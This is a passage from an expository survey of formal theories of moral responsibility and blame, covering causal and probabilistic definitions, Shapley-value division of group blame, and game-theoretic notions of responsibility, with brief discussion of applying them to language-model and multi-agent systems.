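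They treat philosopher Harry Frankfurt's famous case in the same way. Jones poisons Smith without knowing that Black was ready to make him shoot Smith otherwise. Jones could not have prevented the death, but he is blameworthy as long as he thought it might depend on him. If he had been certain that Black had this plan and that it would succeed, his blameworthiness would be 0 even though he meant to kill Smith.

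In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009 draft, published in *Mind* in 2012), Braham and van Hees reach a different verdict on people who are certain of the outcome. On their account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it chose its action autonomously, the action was a NESS cause of the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to avoid causing the outcome, even if it could not have prevented it. They measure this opportunity by an action's "avoidance potential", which the 2009 draft defines as the number of plausible combinations of the other agents' actions under which the action would not be a cause. Beckers restates the condition in terms of probability, so that the agent must have believed that some other action was less likely to cause the outcome. A sniper who knows that his partner will shoot cannot save the victim, but he can avoid being one of the killers,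 so he is responsible if he fires.

Braham and van Hees exclude alternatives that would demand too much of the agent. For example, a driver surrenders his car to a carjacker who threatens to kill him and says he will use the car in a bank robbery, and people are injured in the robbery. The driver could have avoided contributing only by risking his life, so refusal was not an "eligible" alternative and he is not responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would reduce his blameworthiness score by degrees, whereas Braham and van Hees either count an alternative fully or exclude it. They leave a separate moral theory to determine which alternatives are eligible, so this part of the judgement is as open as the choice of N.

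Beckers constructed a case in which an agent makes a harm more likely by minimizing its chance of causing that harm. Two switches control three detonators, any of which can set off a bomb. The first fires if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on switch 1.

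| Assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on switch 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the assassin turns on his switch, switch 2, the bomb is certain to explode. But his action causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, because otherwise the third detonator sets off the bomb without him. If he leaves switch 2 off and his partner turns on switch 1, the first detonator works partly because switch 2 is off. Leaving it off then counts as a cause, even though the third detonator would have been enough. These causal judgments are the same under the NESS test, Beckers's version of it, and Halpern and Pearl's modified definition. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the assassin did the right thing by turning on the switch. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, he is responsible because he knowingly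 raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, which Beckers thinks is obviously the correct answer.

The example is less damaging to Braham and van Hees's original theory than to its translation into causal models. Their framework connects the players' strategies directly to the outcome, with no detonators in between, and the bomb explodes if either switch is on. In that model, turning on switch 2 is certain to be a NESS cause of the explosion and leaving it off cannot be one, so the two conditions agree. But the framework cannot represent whose bullet arrived first. Braham and van Hees also concede that it counts an assassin as a cause of death even if he never fired because he planned to shoot only if his partner's poisoning did not go ahead.

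### Beckers's combined definition

Beckers gives priority to preventing the outcome but does not ignore who causes it. If every member of a well-trained firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them can change the probability of the death. A definition that looks only at that probability leaves nobody responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He therefore holds an agent responsible if its action caused the outcome and the agent believed that at least one of these was true of some alternative:

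- it would have made the outcome less likely;
- it would have left the outcome equally likely but would have been less likely to cause it.

The assassin at switch 2 is responsible under the first clause and the members of the firing squad under the second. But the second clause applies only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose a marksman believes that the prisoner has a 98% chance of dying if he fires and a 99% chance if he refuses, because a better shot would replace him. By firing he minimizes the probability of the death, so neither clause applies, and he is not responsible for a death he causes. Some people would accept that excuse, but it is odd for a difference of one percentage point to decide whether he is responsible.

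For the causal condition, Beckers uses his counterfactual NESS definition. An action must lead to the outcome through a chain of direct NESS causes, and there must be an alternative action that would not have led to it through the same chain or any part of it. This solves the problem of Suzy holding back her rock. When she throws, the chain runs from her throw to her rock hitting the bottle to the bottle shattering. If she had not thrown, the chain would have included an extra step, Billy's rock hitting the bottle, so her throw is a cause. When she does not throw, the actual chain is the longer one. Throwing would have broken the bottle through the shorter chain, which is part of the longer one, so not throwing is not a cause.

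Beckers rejects Halpern and Pearl's modified definition partly because of his variant of the gun-loading story, in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not. The modified definition makes A's loading part of a cause of the death. If A loaded the gun expecting B to shoot, he also believed that he was making the death more likely, so he counts as responsible for a death to which he contributed nothing. Under the NESS test, loading the gun could contribute only together with B's shot, and B never shot, so A's loading is not a cause. It is not a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition either.

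Another of his counterexamples comes from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. A gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting a victim. They all fire at once, and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill. Under the modified definition, the leader is the only cause, because nobody would have fired without him and so the death depends on him alone. Under the counterfactual NESS definition, every man who fired is also a cause.

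Even with the counterfactual condition, the verdict can still depend on the choice of model. In *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, Beckers (2019) described Jones, who injects a patient he dislikes with a medicine he knows the patient is allergic to, and the patient dies from the reaction. Jones did not know that the patient also had a fatal disease and would have died without the injection. Beckers thought Jones responsible and used the plain NESS test, which counts the injection as a cause. He objected that under Halpern and Pearl's definition the injection is not a cause, but becomes one if the disease is replaced by a gunman who will shoot the patient unless Jones injects him. Beckers's own later definition has the same weakness. In the disease model, withholding the injection leads directly to death, and that short chain is contained in the chain from injection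 to reaction to death, so the injection fails the test. Adding a variable for the gunman adds a step to the alternative chain, so the injection passes.

To turn his definition into a degree, Beckers first takes the alternatives that make the outcome least likely and, among these, picks one that is least likely to cause it. Call it a″. If the agent is responsible at all, its degree of responsibility is

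[P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a″)] + α × max(0, P(a causes it) − P(a″ causes it))

where α is the weight given to causing the outcome. The assassin at switch 2 scores 0.4, since he was less likely to cause the explosion by turning the switch on and the second term is therefore 0. A firing-squad member who is certain that all the shots will strike together scores exactly α. In another of Beckers's examples, two assassins shoot at once, but one is reliable and the other almost always loses his nerve. If the reliable one thought his partner had a 10% chance of shooting, and the partner thought he had a 90% chance, the reliable one scores 0.9 + α and his partner 0.1 + α. Beckers argues that this fits experiments on typical and atypical actions. He does not propose a value for α, however, and the firing squad's entire responsibility depends on it. The total can also be greater than 1, so one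 cannot compare it directly with Chockler and Halpern's scores.

### Ignorance as an excuse

If blame depends on what an agent believed, an agent can apparently reduce its blame by learning less. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, so if he runs over a pedestrian, his blameworthiness is low when calculated from his own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the formula works with any probabilities, so one can use those the driver should have had. They say the same about a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. This corrects the result in both cases, but the score then measures how far the agent fell short of a standard that someone has to set. They concede that people would be far from fully agreeing on the probabilities and utilities of a "reasonable" person.

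One could instead judge the doctor's earlier decision not to read the warnings, using what he believed then. If he thought that reading them would make a fatal mistake less likely, he is to blame on his own probabilities. But if he honestly believed that the warnings were useless, this approach gives no grounds for blaming him. Philosophers disagree about whether blame in such cases requires actual awareness of wrongdoing or only the capacity for awareness, a debate described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

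*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two corresponding models for assigning responsibility. The intention-based model requires actual knowledge of the relevant facts, while the negligence-based model requires the agent to understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. Replacing the driver's beliefs moves Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure from the first model to the second. Braham and van Hees mostly avoid the problem by assuming that everyone knows what each combination of actions would lead to and is uncertain only about what the others will do, which rules out cases such as a doctor who doesn't know about a side effect.

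### Belief and control in a language-model agent

Control is the easier of the two conditions to apply to software. Beckers counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the program's control, so a language model that invents a dose controls that action if its program ran correctly. The negligence model in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* also defines control broadly, requiring only that the agent caused the damage. The intention model requires a free and voluntary choice, which is much harder to establish for a program.

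Belief is harder, because the formulas need a probability for the outcome under every available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not simply "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes considerable computation. They suggest trying sets of probabilities instead of single ones, or decision rules other than maximizing expected utility. With a language model, it is also unclear whose beliefs to use. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the agent likely to have written the text so far, and that these inferred beliefs and goals shape what it writes next. If so, a belief that an investigator finds in the dose-guide agent might belong to the kind of writer its instructions suggest, and different instructions might produce a different belief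 about the same drug.

Testing for intention is difficult for a related reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention formally and applies the definition to language models. It assumes that a system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far language models do this. The same objection applies to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, because they assume that the agent maximizes expected utility over causal models.

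Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, avoid these questions by assigning responsibility to the people and organizations that develop, deploy or maintain each component of a system. A party's responsibility is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, but only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen that harm. They chose this objective standard so that nobody can escape responsibility by "manufacturing ignorance" through poor documentation or inadequate safety assessments. For the overdose, an investigator would need to establish what the checking agent's developer should have known about missed errors, not what the agent itself believed.

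## Dividing a group's blame into shares

A hundred fishermen share a lake, and if ten or more of them overfish this year, the fish will die out. Each man expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. He did not believe his own choice would affect the outcome, so his individual blameworthiness is close to 0. Substituting a reasonable person's beliefs corrected the drunk driver's score, but it doesn't help here because the fishermen's predictions came true. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) instead calculates how blameworthy the group is and then divides that blame among its members.

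### The cost of coordination

A group could have acted differently if its members had coordinated. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor each catch, or lobbied for a legal limit. Modelling every such step would be extremely difficult, so Friedenberg and Halpern model only the results. For each coalition G, they consider the epistemic states that G could have brought about by coordinating, and assign each a cost, which covers both the coordination and what the members then do. Let E be the epistemic state without the coordination and E′ one that G could have brought about. The group's blameworthiness relative to E′ follows the formula for individuals, with E and E′ in place of the two actions. Its overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any E′ it could have brought about. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that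 the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If they could have imposed an effective fine at low cost, the group's blameworthiness is high, whether or not they would have wanted the fine.

### The Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern then set three conditions for dividing the blame:

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change their shares.
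- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every coalition's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule meets all three, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, and record how much each adds to the group's blameworthiness when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. With n agents, and v(S) for the blameworthiness of coalition S, agent i's share is

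Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

This rule can divide the $100 bill for the bottle that Suzy and Billy threw rocks at. Suppose each knew that the other would throw, and they could have agreed at no cost not to throw. Neither could have saved the bottle alone, so v is 0 for each child and 1 for the pair. Whoever joins the pair second adds 1 to v, and each child is second in half of the orders, so each owes $50. Billy pays half even though his rock hit nothing, because v depends only on what each coalition could have prevented.

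The Shapley value takes account of every coalition, unlike a score based on the smallest change, such as Chockler and Halpern's. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which assigns responsibility to the states of a system, explains that a smallest-change score ranks a state decisive in one combination of size three above one decisive in hundreds of combinations of size four. The Shapley value reverses this ranking.

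However, if the 100 fishermen are all alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each man's share is 1/100, which is hardly more than the original score that seemed too low. With 10,000 fishermen, it would be 1/10,000. Any rule that divides a fixed total equally gives each member of a large group a small share, so the new definition mainly adds a statement about the group.

### A committee of seven

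Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone thinks the bill should pass, but members may benefit from voting no as long as it passes without their votes. Five members vote no, so the bill fails.

The first member votes no. She believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, raising everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. On these beliefs, the bill has a 54.4% chance of passing. If all seven applied pressure, the chance would be 99.8%, a difference of 0.453. The published results fit N = 5,000, so the cost of 700 reduces the difference by 14%, to give a group blameworthiness of 0.390. The first member's share is 0.073.

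The second member has the same beliefs, except that changing her vote would cost only 500. The group's blame is still 0.390, because the best option for all seven is still to apply pressure without changing her vote. But in coalitions of up to four, the best option now includes changing it, so her share rises to 0.120. A third member thinks pressure would be less effective, at 3n points. This lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but raises her share to 0.079, because her vote matters more when pressure is less effective.

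The sixth member has the same beliefs as the first but votes yes. Her share of the blame is still 0.022, out of 0.157 for the group, because she could have put pressure on the others.

These shares don't add up to a single total, because each comes from a different member's beliefs and efficiency holds only within one epistemic state. On the first member's beliefs, her six colleagues are indistinguishable, so they divide the remaining 0.317 equally and get about 0.053 each. That includes the sixth member, who gets less than half as much on her own beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is "certainly not clear" what a group's epistemic state should be, and leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

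### Two cars at an icy junction

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, extends the approach to games with several steps that involve chance. The value of a coalition is the probability of the outcome if its members keep to their actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, calculated from these coalition values.

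In one example, two autonomous cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For car 2, the probability is 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one of them stops.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Cars that brake instead | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 | 0.6 |
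| Car 2 | Car 1 | 0.2 |
| Both | Neither | 1 |

If car 1 joins the coalition first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. If it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and neither car is responsible for the other 0.12, the risk that would have remained if both had braked.

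Car 1 gets the larger share because its braking would have done more to prevent the crash. If car 2 could always stop, the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0. The rule therefore favours a car with bad brakes. Its owner may be at fault for sending it out in the snow, but the shares don't include that fault because the game begins after that decision.

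The shares also depend on what one assumes about the agents outside a coalition. Mu and Najib assume that these agents do their best to prevent the outcome. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a baseline that replaces every action with one that experts have marked as safe, and divides the extra risk among individual actions, so the result depends on which actions the experts consider safe.

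### Widening the outcome

Mu and Najib also state that an agent's share cannot fall when the outcome becomes broader. More precisely, if one outcome implies another, and the agents could have given the second a probability below 1, then an agent's share for the second is at least as large as its share for the first. A simple case shows that this is false. Two agents each set off their own alarm, and neither can affect the other's. Under Mu and Najib's definition, the coalition values are:

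| Coalition | "Alarm 1 rings" | "Alarm 1 or alarm 2 rings" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both agents | 1 | 1 |

For "alarm 1 rings", agent 1 adds 1 whether it joins first or second, so its share is 1. For the broader outcome "at least one alarm rings", it adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 1/2. The case meets the conditions, because the first outcome implies the second and both agents could have kept quiet.

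The proof correctly shows that no coalition's value is lower for the broader outcome. It then concludes that no agent's share is lower either, which doesn't follow, because shares depend on the differences between coalition values. Mu and Najib use the same step to argue that an agent's share for "A or B" is never more than the sum of its shares for A and for B. This claim is false even with one agent. Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons. The first makes exactly one of two alarms ring, chosen by a coin toss. The second makes both ring or neither, also decided by a coin toss. Each alarm has a 50% chance of ringing whichever button the agent presses, so the agent's share for each alarm is 0. But if it presses the first button, its share for "at least one alarm rings" is 1/2, because the second button would have lowered the probability of that outcome from 1 to 1/2.

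These errors let an investigator halve agent 1's share by reporting that "an alarm went off" instead of "alarm 1 went off", though they don't affect the division of the total or the equal treatment of equal agents. The smaller share may be reasonable, since agent 2 could have caused the broader outcome alone, but someone has to decide how to describe the failure before calculating the shares.

### When doing better earns more blame

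Shares can also create bad incentives. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams whose members all work for the same reward. The total to divide is the team's inefficiency, Δ, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward from the team's actual strategies. For a coalition S, Δ_S is how much the team would have gained if the members of S had switched to their best joint strategy while everyone else kept theirs. At the icy junction, counting the probability of a crash as the loss, Δ_S is 0.8 for car 1 alone, 0.4 for car 2 alone and 0.88 for both. The Shapley value again gives car 1 a share of 0.64 and car 2 a share of 0.24.

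One desired property is performance monotonicity, which means that if one agent changes its strategy while the others keep theirs, and the team does at least as well as before, that agent's blame should not increase. The Shapley value does not have this property. Suppose two agents are preparing a report that is worth 10 if each writes its half and nothing if only one half is written. Agent 1 can also write a short summary worth 2, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 does nothing.

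| Agent 1's choice | Team's reward | Agent 1's Shapley share | Agent 2's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write its half | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Write the summary | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If agent 1 writes the summary instead of its half of the report, the team gets a better result, but agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 4. When agent 1 writes its half, agent 2 could have rescued the whole report, so agent 2 gets most of the blame. When agent 1 writes the summary, neither agent can improve the result alone, so they share the loss equally. An agent that wanted to minimize its blame would therefore write the useless half-report instead of the summary.

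Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem while also distributing exactly Δ, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to agents that make no difference to any coalition. They compare the Shapley value with four other methods:

- Marginal contribution gives each agent the amount by which it could have improved the result alone. At the icy junction this is 0.8 and 0.4, which is more than the 0.88 available.
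- The Banzhaf index averages an agent's contributions with equal weight on every coalition, where the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of joining.
- Max-efficient rationality distributes as much blame as possible without giving any coalition S more than Δ_S.
- Average participation, their own method, splits each coalition's Δ_S equally among its members, leaving out any agent that makes no difference to any coalition, and then averages over all non-empty coalitions.

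Under average participation, agent 1's blame in the report example falls from 2.33 to 1.33 when it writes the summary. At the icy junction, the method gives the cars 0.41 and 0.28, a total of 0.69. In general, the method satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares strategies that leave the same set of agents able to make a difference. It never distributes more than Δ and often distributes much less.

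The researchers tested this in a game where four agents choose between an upper and a lower path. Their choices have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earns a reward when the weights on the lower path reach a threshold. All four agents always take the upper path, so the team always fails. Across four versions of the game, the threshold rises so that at least one, two, three or all four agents would have to switch. The rules of the game imply these totals, as multiples of Δ:

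| Method | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two agents are needed, the Banzhaf index assigns the team too much blame, because there are ten ways for one agent to complete a successful coalition and their weights of 1/8 each add up to 10/8. Average participation never assigns too much, but it leaves 93% of the loss unassigned if success needs all four agents. This is a serious weakness because the reason for considering groups was to handle cases that need coordination.

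A second experiment tested performance monotonicity. One agent steers across a grid, and another, which plans using a model of the first agent's behavior, can override it for a small penalty. Under average participation and marginal contribution, the overriding agent gets the least blame when its model is correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could reduce its blame by planning with a wrong model.

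All these calculations require the agents' strategies, which an investigator may know only roughly. In the experiments, Shapley shares calculated from estimated strategies typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent no more than the smallest share that any plausible set of strategies would give it. They named this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. It protects individual agents but leaves more of the loss unassigned. Computing the shares this way took about 92 seconds in the four-agent game, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value.

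### Blame that belongs only to the group

In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), the philosopher David Cooper argues that some groups deserve blame that no calculation can divide among their members. He compares this to a stew, which can be delicious even when none of its ingredients is delicious alone. In his example, a tennis club closes because it had no team spirit. The members paid their subscriptions promptly, the committee tried hard, and people stopped coming to the social evenings only because the evenings were always miserable. Every member did as much as one could expect of a member, yet the club did worse than one could expect of a club. Cooper allows that a detailed enough description of the members might imply that the club would fail, but it need not imply that any of them is to blame.

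Friedenberg and Halpern think that Cooper would reject Efficiency in such cases. He would probably also object to their definition of group blameworthiness, because he thinks a group can be responsible for an outcome it could not have avoided. If no feasible agreement among the members could have kept the club open, Friedenberg and Halpern's formula gives the club a blameworthiness of 0, which Cooper would reject. If a feasible agreement could have done so, Efficiency requires dividing the blame among people who did everything one could ask of them, which he would also reject.

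Downie (1969), in a reply also called *Collective Responsibility*, agrees that in one sense a group's responsibility cannot be reduced to that of its members, but argues that this is not moral responsibility. On his view, the tennis association could strike the club off its list without anyone being morally to blame. Cooper (1969), in *Collective Responsibility—Again*, answers that he does connect responsibility with whether blame is fitting. He had rejected only the idea that responsibility depends on whether blame is effective.

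One could also defend the formulas by treating a share as a measure of influence. A Shapley share would then measure how much a member could have changed the outcome, on average, without implying that she did anything wrong. This answers Cooper's objection to the arithmetic, but it makes "blameworthiness" a misleading name for the result. The sixth committee member has a share of 0.022 in the defeat of a bill she voted for, but that number does not show whether she failed to do anything her colleagues could reasonably have expected.

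## Responsibility as the power to prevent

The committee member who voted for the bill still shared the blame for its defeat because she could have pressured her colleagues. Many game theorists and logicians base responsibility on this kind of power. They hold an agent or coalition responsible for an outcome if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen, which requires a strategy that works whatever everyone else does. The but-for test is weaker because it is applied with everyone else's behavior held fixed.

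Whether an agent is responsible for an outcome can depend on when each agent acts. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows this with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump a load of pollutant into one of two lakes: A or B for factory 1, B or C for factory 2, and A or C for factory 3. Two loads in one lake kill the fish there. If all three factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two can always choose the same lake. No factory is then responsible for any dead fish. But if they choose in turn, and factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks B, factory 3 can save all the fish by picking C. If it picks A instead, it is responsible for the deaths.

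### Game trees and what the players know

A game tree represents the order of moves. Play starts at the root, and every branching point belongs to one agent or to chance. Each branch is an action, and each endpoint is labeled with whether the outcome happened. Positions that an agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and the agent must act the same way at all of them. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Neither can guarantee a match alone, but they can as a coalition, because Baier and colleagues assume that coalition members share what they know.

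An agent can also have a move that would prevent the outcome but not know which one it is. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes the usual remedy of holding an agent responsible only if it had a preventive strategy and knew what it was. Baier and colleagues make this knowledge precise by requiring a single strategy that works from every position in the information set.

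### Three kinds of responsibility on one tree

Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility. In each case, the coalition must have no superfluous members.

- Forward responsibility: before the game begins, the coalition has a strategy that rules out the outcome.
- Strategic backward responsibility: the outcome has happened, but at some point along the way the coalition had a strategy that would have ruled it out and knew enough to use it.
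- Causal backward responsibility: the coalition could have avoided the outcome with a different strategy, given the strategies that the others were following and the actual results of chance. It need not have known this.

Each agent's score is its Shapley value in the game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise.

The three scores differ in a version of the gun-loading story. Guard 1 decides whether to load guard 2's gun. Guard 2 decides whether to pull the trigger, without knowing if the gun is loaded. Guard 3 has a loaded gun of his own and sees what the others did before he decides whether to shoot. Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not pull the trigger, and guard 3 shoots and kills the prisoner.

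| Kind of responsibility | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 would have shot anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 would not have shot had guard 1 left the gun empty | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

At the start, guard 3 cannot save the prisoner alone, because the other two could kill the prisoner without him. He needs either guard 1 or guard 2 to cooperate, so he belongs to both coalitions with forward responsibility and gets the largest share. When his turn comes, he knows that guard 2 has not fired. He can now save the prisoner by himself, so he gets all of the strategic responsibility. The causal scores depend on what he would have done if guard 1 had left the gun empty. If he shot only to finish what the others had started, the prisoner would also have lived if guard 1 had not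 loaded the gun.

An agent can bear more responsibility if others would have followed its example. Suppose three accident victims each need first aid from a different person, and four bystanders arrive one after another. The first helps and the other three do not. Saving everyone would have taken two more helpers, so the three who do not help have causal shares of 1/3 each. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the shares of the second and fourth fall to 1/6 each.

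In the example of the ten marksmen, nobody knows who has the live bullet, so only all ten together could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. Each man therefore has a strategic share of 1/10, while the man with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. Here the strategic share equals Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, and the causal share equals their degree of responsibility. Unlike the degree of blame, however, the strategic share does not depend on probabilities. If everyone had thought it 90% likely that a particular man had the bullet, his degree of blame would be 0.9, but his strategic share would still be 1/10.

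Requiring a guarantee is also too strict when the outcome depends partly on chance. At the icy junction, the cars had a 12% risk of crashing even if both braked. No coalition could have ruled out a crash, so nobody has forward or strategic responsibility for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* avoids this result by measuring changes in the probability of the outcome.

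Baier and colleagues prove that a coalition has forward responsibility for an outcome if and only if it contains a strategically responsible coalition for every play that ends in that outcome, and no smaller coalition within it meets this condition. An engineer could therefore examine each way a failure could happen to work out who has the power to rule it out.

### Translating causal models into games

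Baier and colleagues turn a causal model into a game in which each variable is a player, its possible values are the player's actions, and its equation is the player's strategy. They prove that a set of variables is causally backward responsible for an outcome in this game exactly when it is a but-for cause, meaning that changing the whole set would have prevented the outcome and changing only part of it would not.

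Suzy and Billy each have a causal share of 1/2, the same split as for the $100 bill. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, contrast this with Chockler and Halpern's score, which is 0 for Billy. They favour equal shares because both children did the same thing with the same information. They also object that Halpern's definition distinguishes between the children by holding Billy's miss fixed, although nobody chose that miss.

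Their own definition has the same problem as Halpern's in Beckers's variant of the gun-loading story, where C shoots only if B does not. A and B form a causally responsible coalition, so A's share of responsibility is 1/6, even though B never fired the gun A loaded.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses a different translation, in which only the agents' variables become moves and all other variables follow the equations. In its example, a semi-autonomous car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. A detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal is a but-for cause of this result. In the game, the detector could have caused a collision by not sending the signal, provided the driver and the assistant followed their equations.

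Halpern's modified definition is harder to translate because a cause may depend on a "witness", the set of variables that the test holds fixed. Showing that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter requires a game in which Billy's rock is certain to miss, so that Suzy can save the bottle by not throwing. But the witness must be known before the game can be built, so the game does not help find the cause.

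If the witness consists only of agents' actions, Kerkhove and colleagues keep the original game and add those agents to the coalition. They state that the suspected cause is a cause with that witness if and only if the enlarged coalition could have avoided the outcome. The "if" part is false. The two assassins could have spared their victim by both holding fire, but the first shot is not a cause with the second shot as its witness, because the second shot would have killed him anyway. The proof assumes that the added agents repeat their actual actions, but the statement does not include this condition.

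Each of these games covers only one context, and the method works only for deterministic models without loops. Both translations go from causal models to games. To translate a game into a causal model, one can write each agent's strategy as an equation. But a standard causal model has no information sets, so one would have to record separately what each agent knew, for example in Chockler and Halpern's epistemic states.

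### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

A tree becomes very large when agents have many moves. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, use a more compact model in which each agent follows a fixed list of actions. They define three ways in which an agent can be causally responsible for an outcome that was not inevitable:

- Active: its actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
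- Passive: it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the others did what they actually did.
- Contributive: it belonged to a coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the other members alone would not have done so.

Passive responsibility is the but-for test for a single agent. Contributive responsibility, which comes from Braham and van Hees, applies the NESS idea to coalitions. To show why it is needed, Parker and colleagues describe three men who push a heavy car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man's push guaranteed the fall, and none of them could have prevented it by stopping alone. But any two of them were enough to guarantee it, while one was not, so each man is contributively responsible.

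| Case | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assassins shoot, and either shot is enough | Both | Neither | Both |
| Two cars enter a junction at once and collide | Neither | Both | Both |
| Three men push a car, and two are enough | None | None | All three |

Fixed lists of actions leave out how agents react to one another. The test holds guard 3's shot fixed, so guard 1 has no passive responsibility for the prisoner's death, even if guard 3 would not have fired had the gun been empty.

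Parker and colleagues also define an "agentive" version of each notion, which requires the agent to know that its actions would, or in some cases might, lead to the outcome. For active responsibility, the agent's actions must have guaranteed the outcome in every starting situation that it considered possible. For the other two notions, the agent only has to have considered the outcome possible. This requirement makes no difference, because in this model the agent always considers anything that actually happens possible. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that the agent considered the outcome reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

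### Seeing to it that something happens

Suppose factory 1 picks lake A and factory 2 picks lake C. Some fish will die whatever factory 3 does, so factory 3 is not responsible. Factory 2 isn't responsible either, because it could never guarantee that the fish would survive. If it had picked B, factory 3 could still have picked A. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge the objection that factory 2 made the deaths unavoidable.

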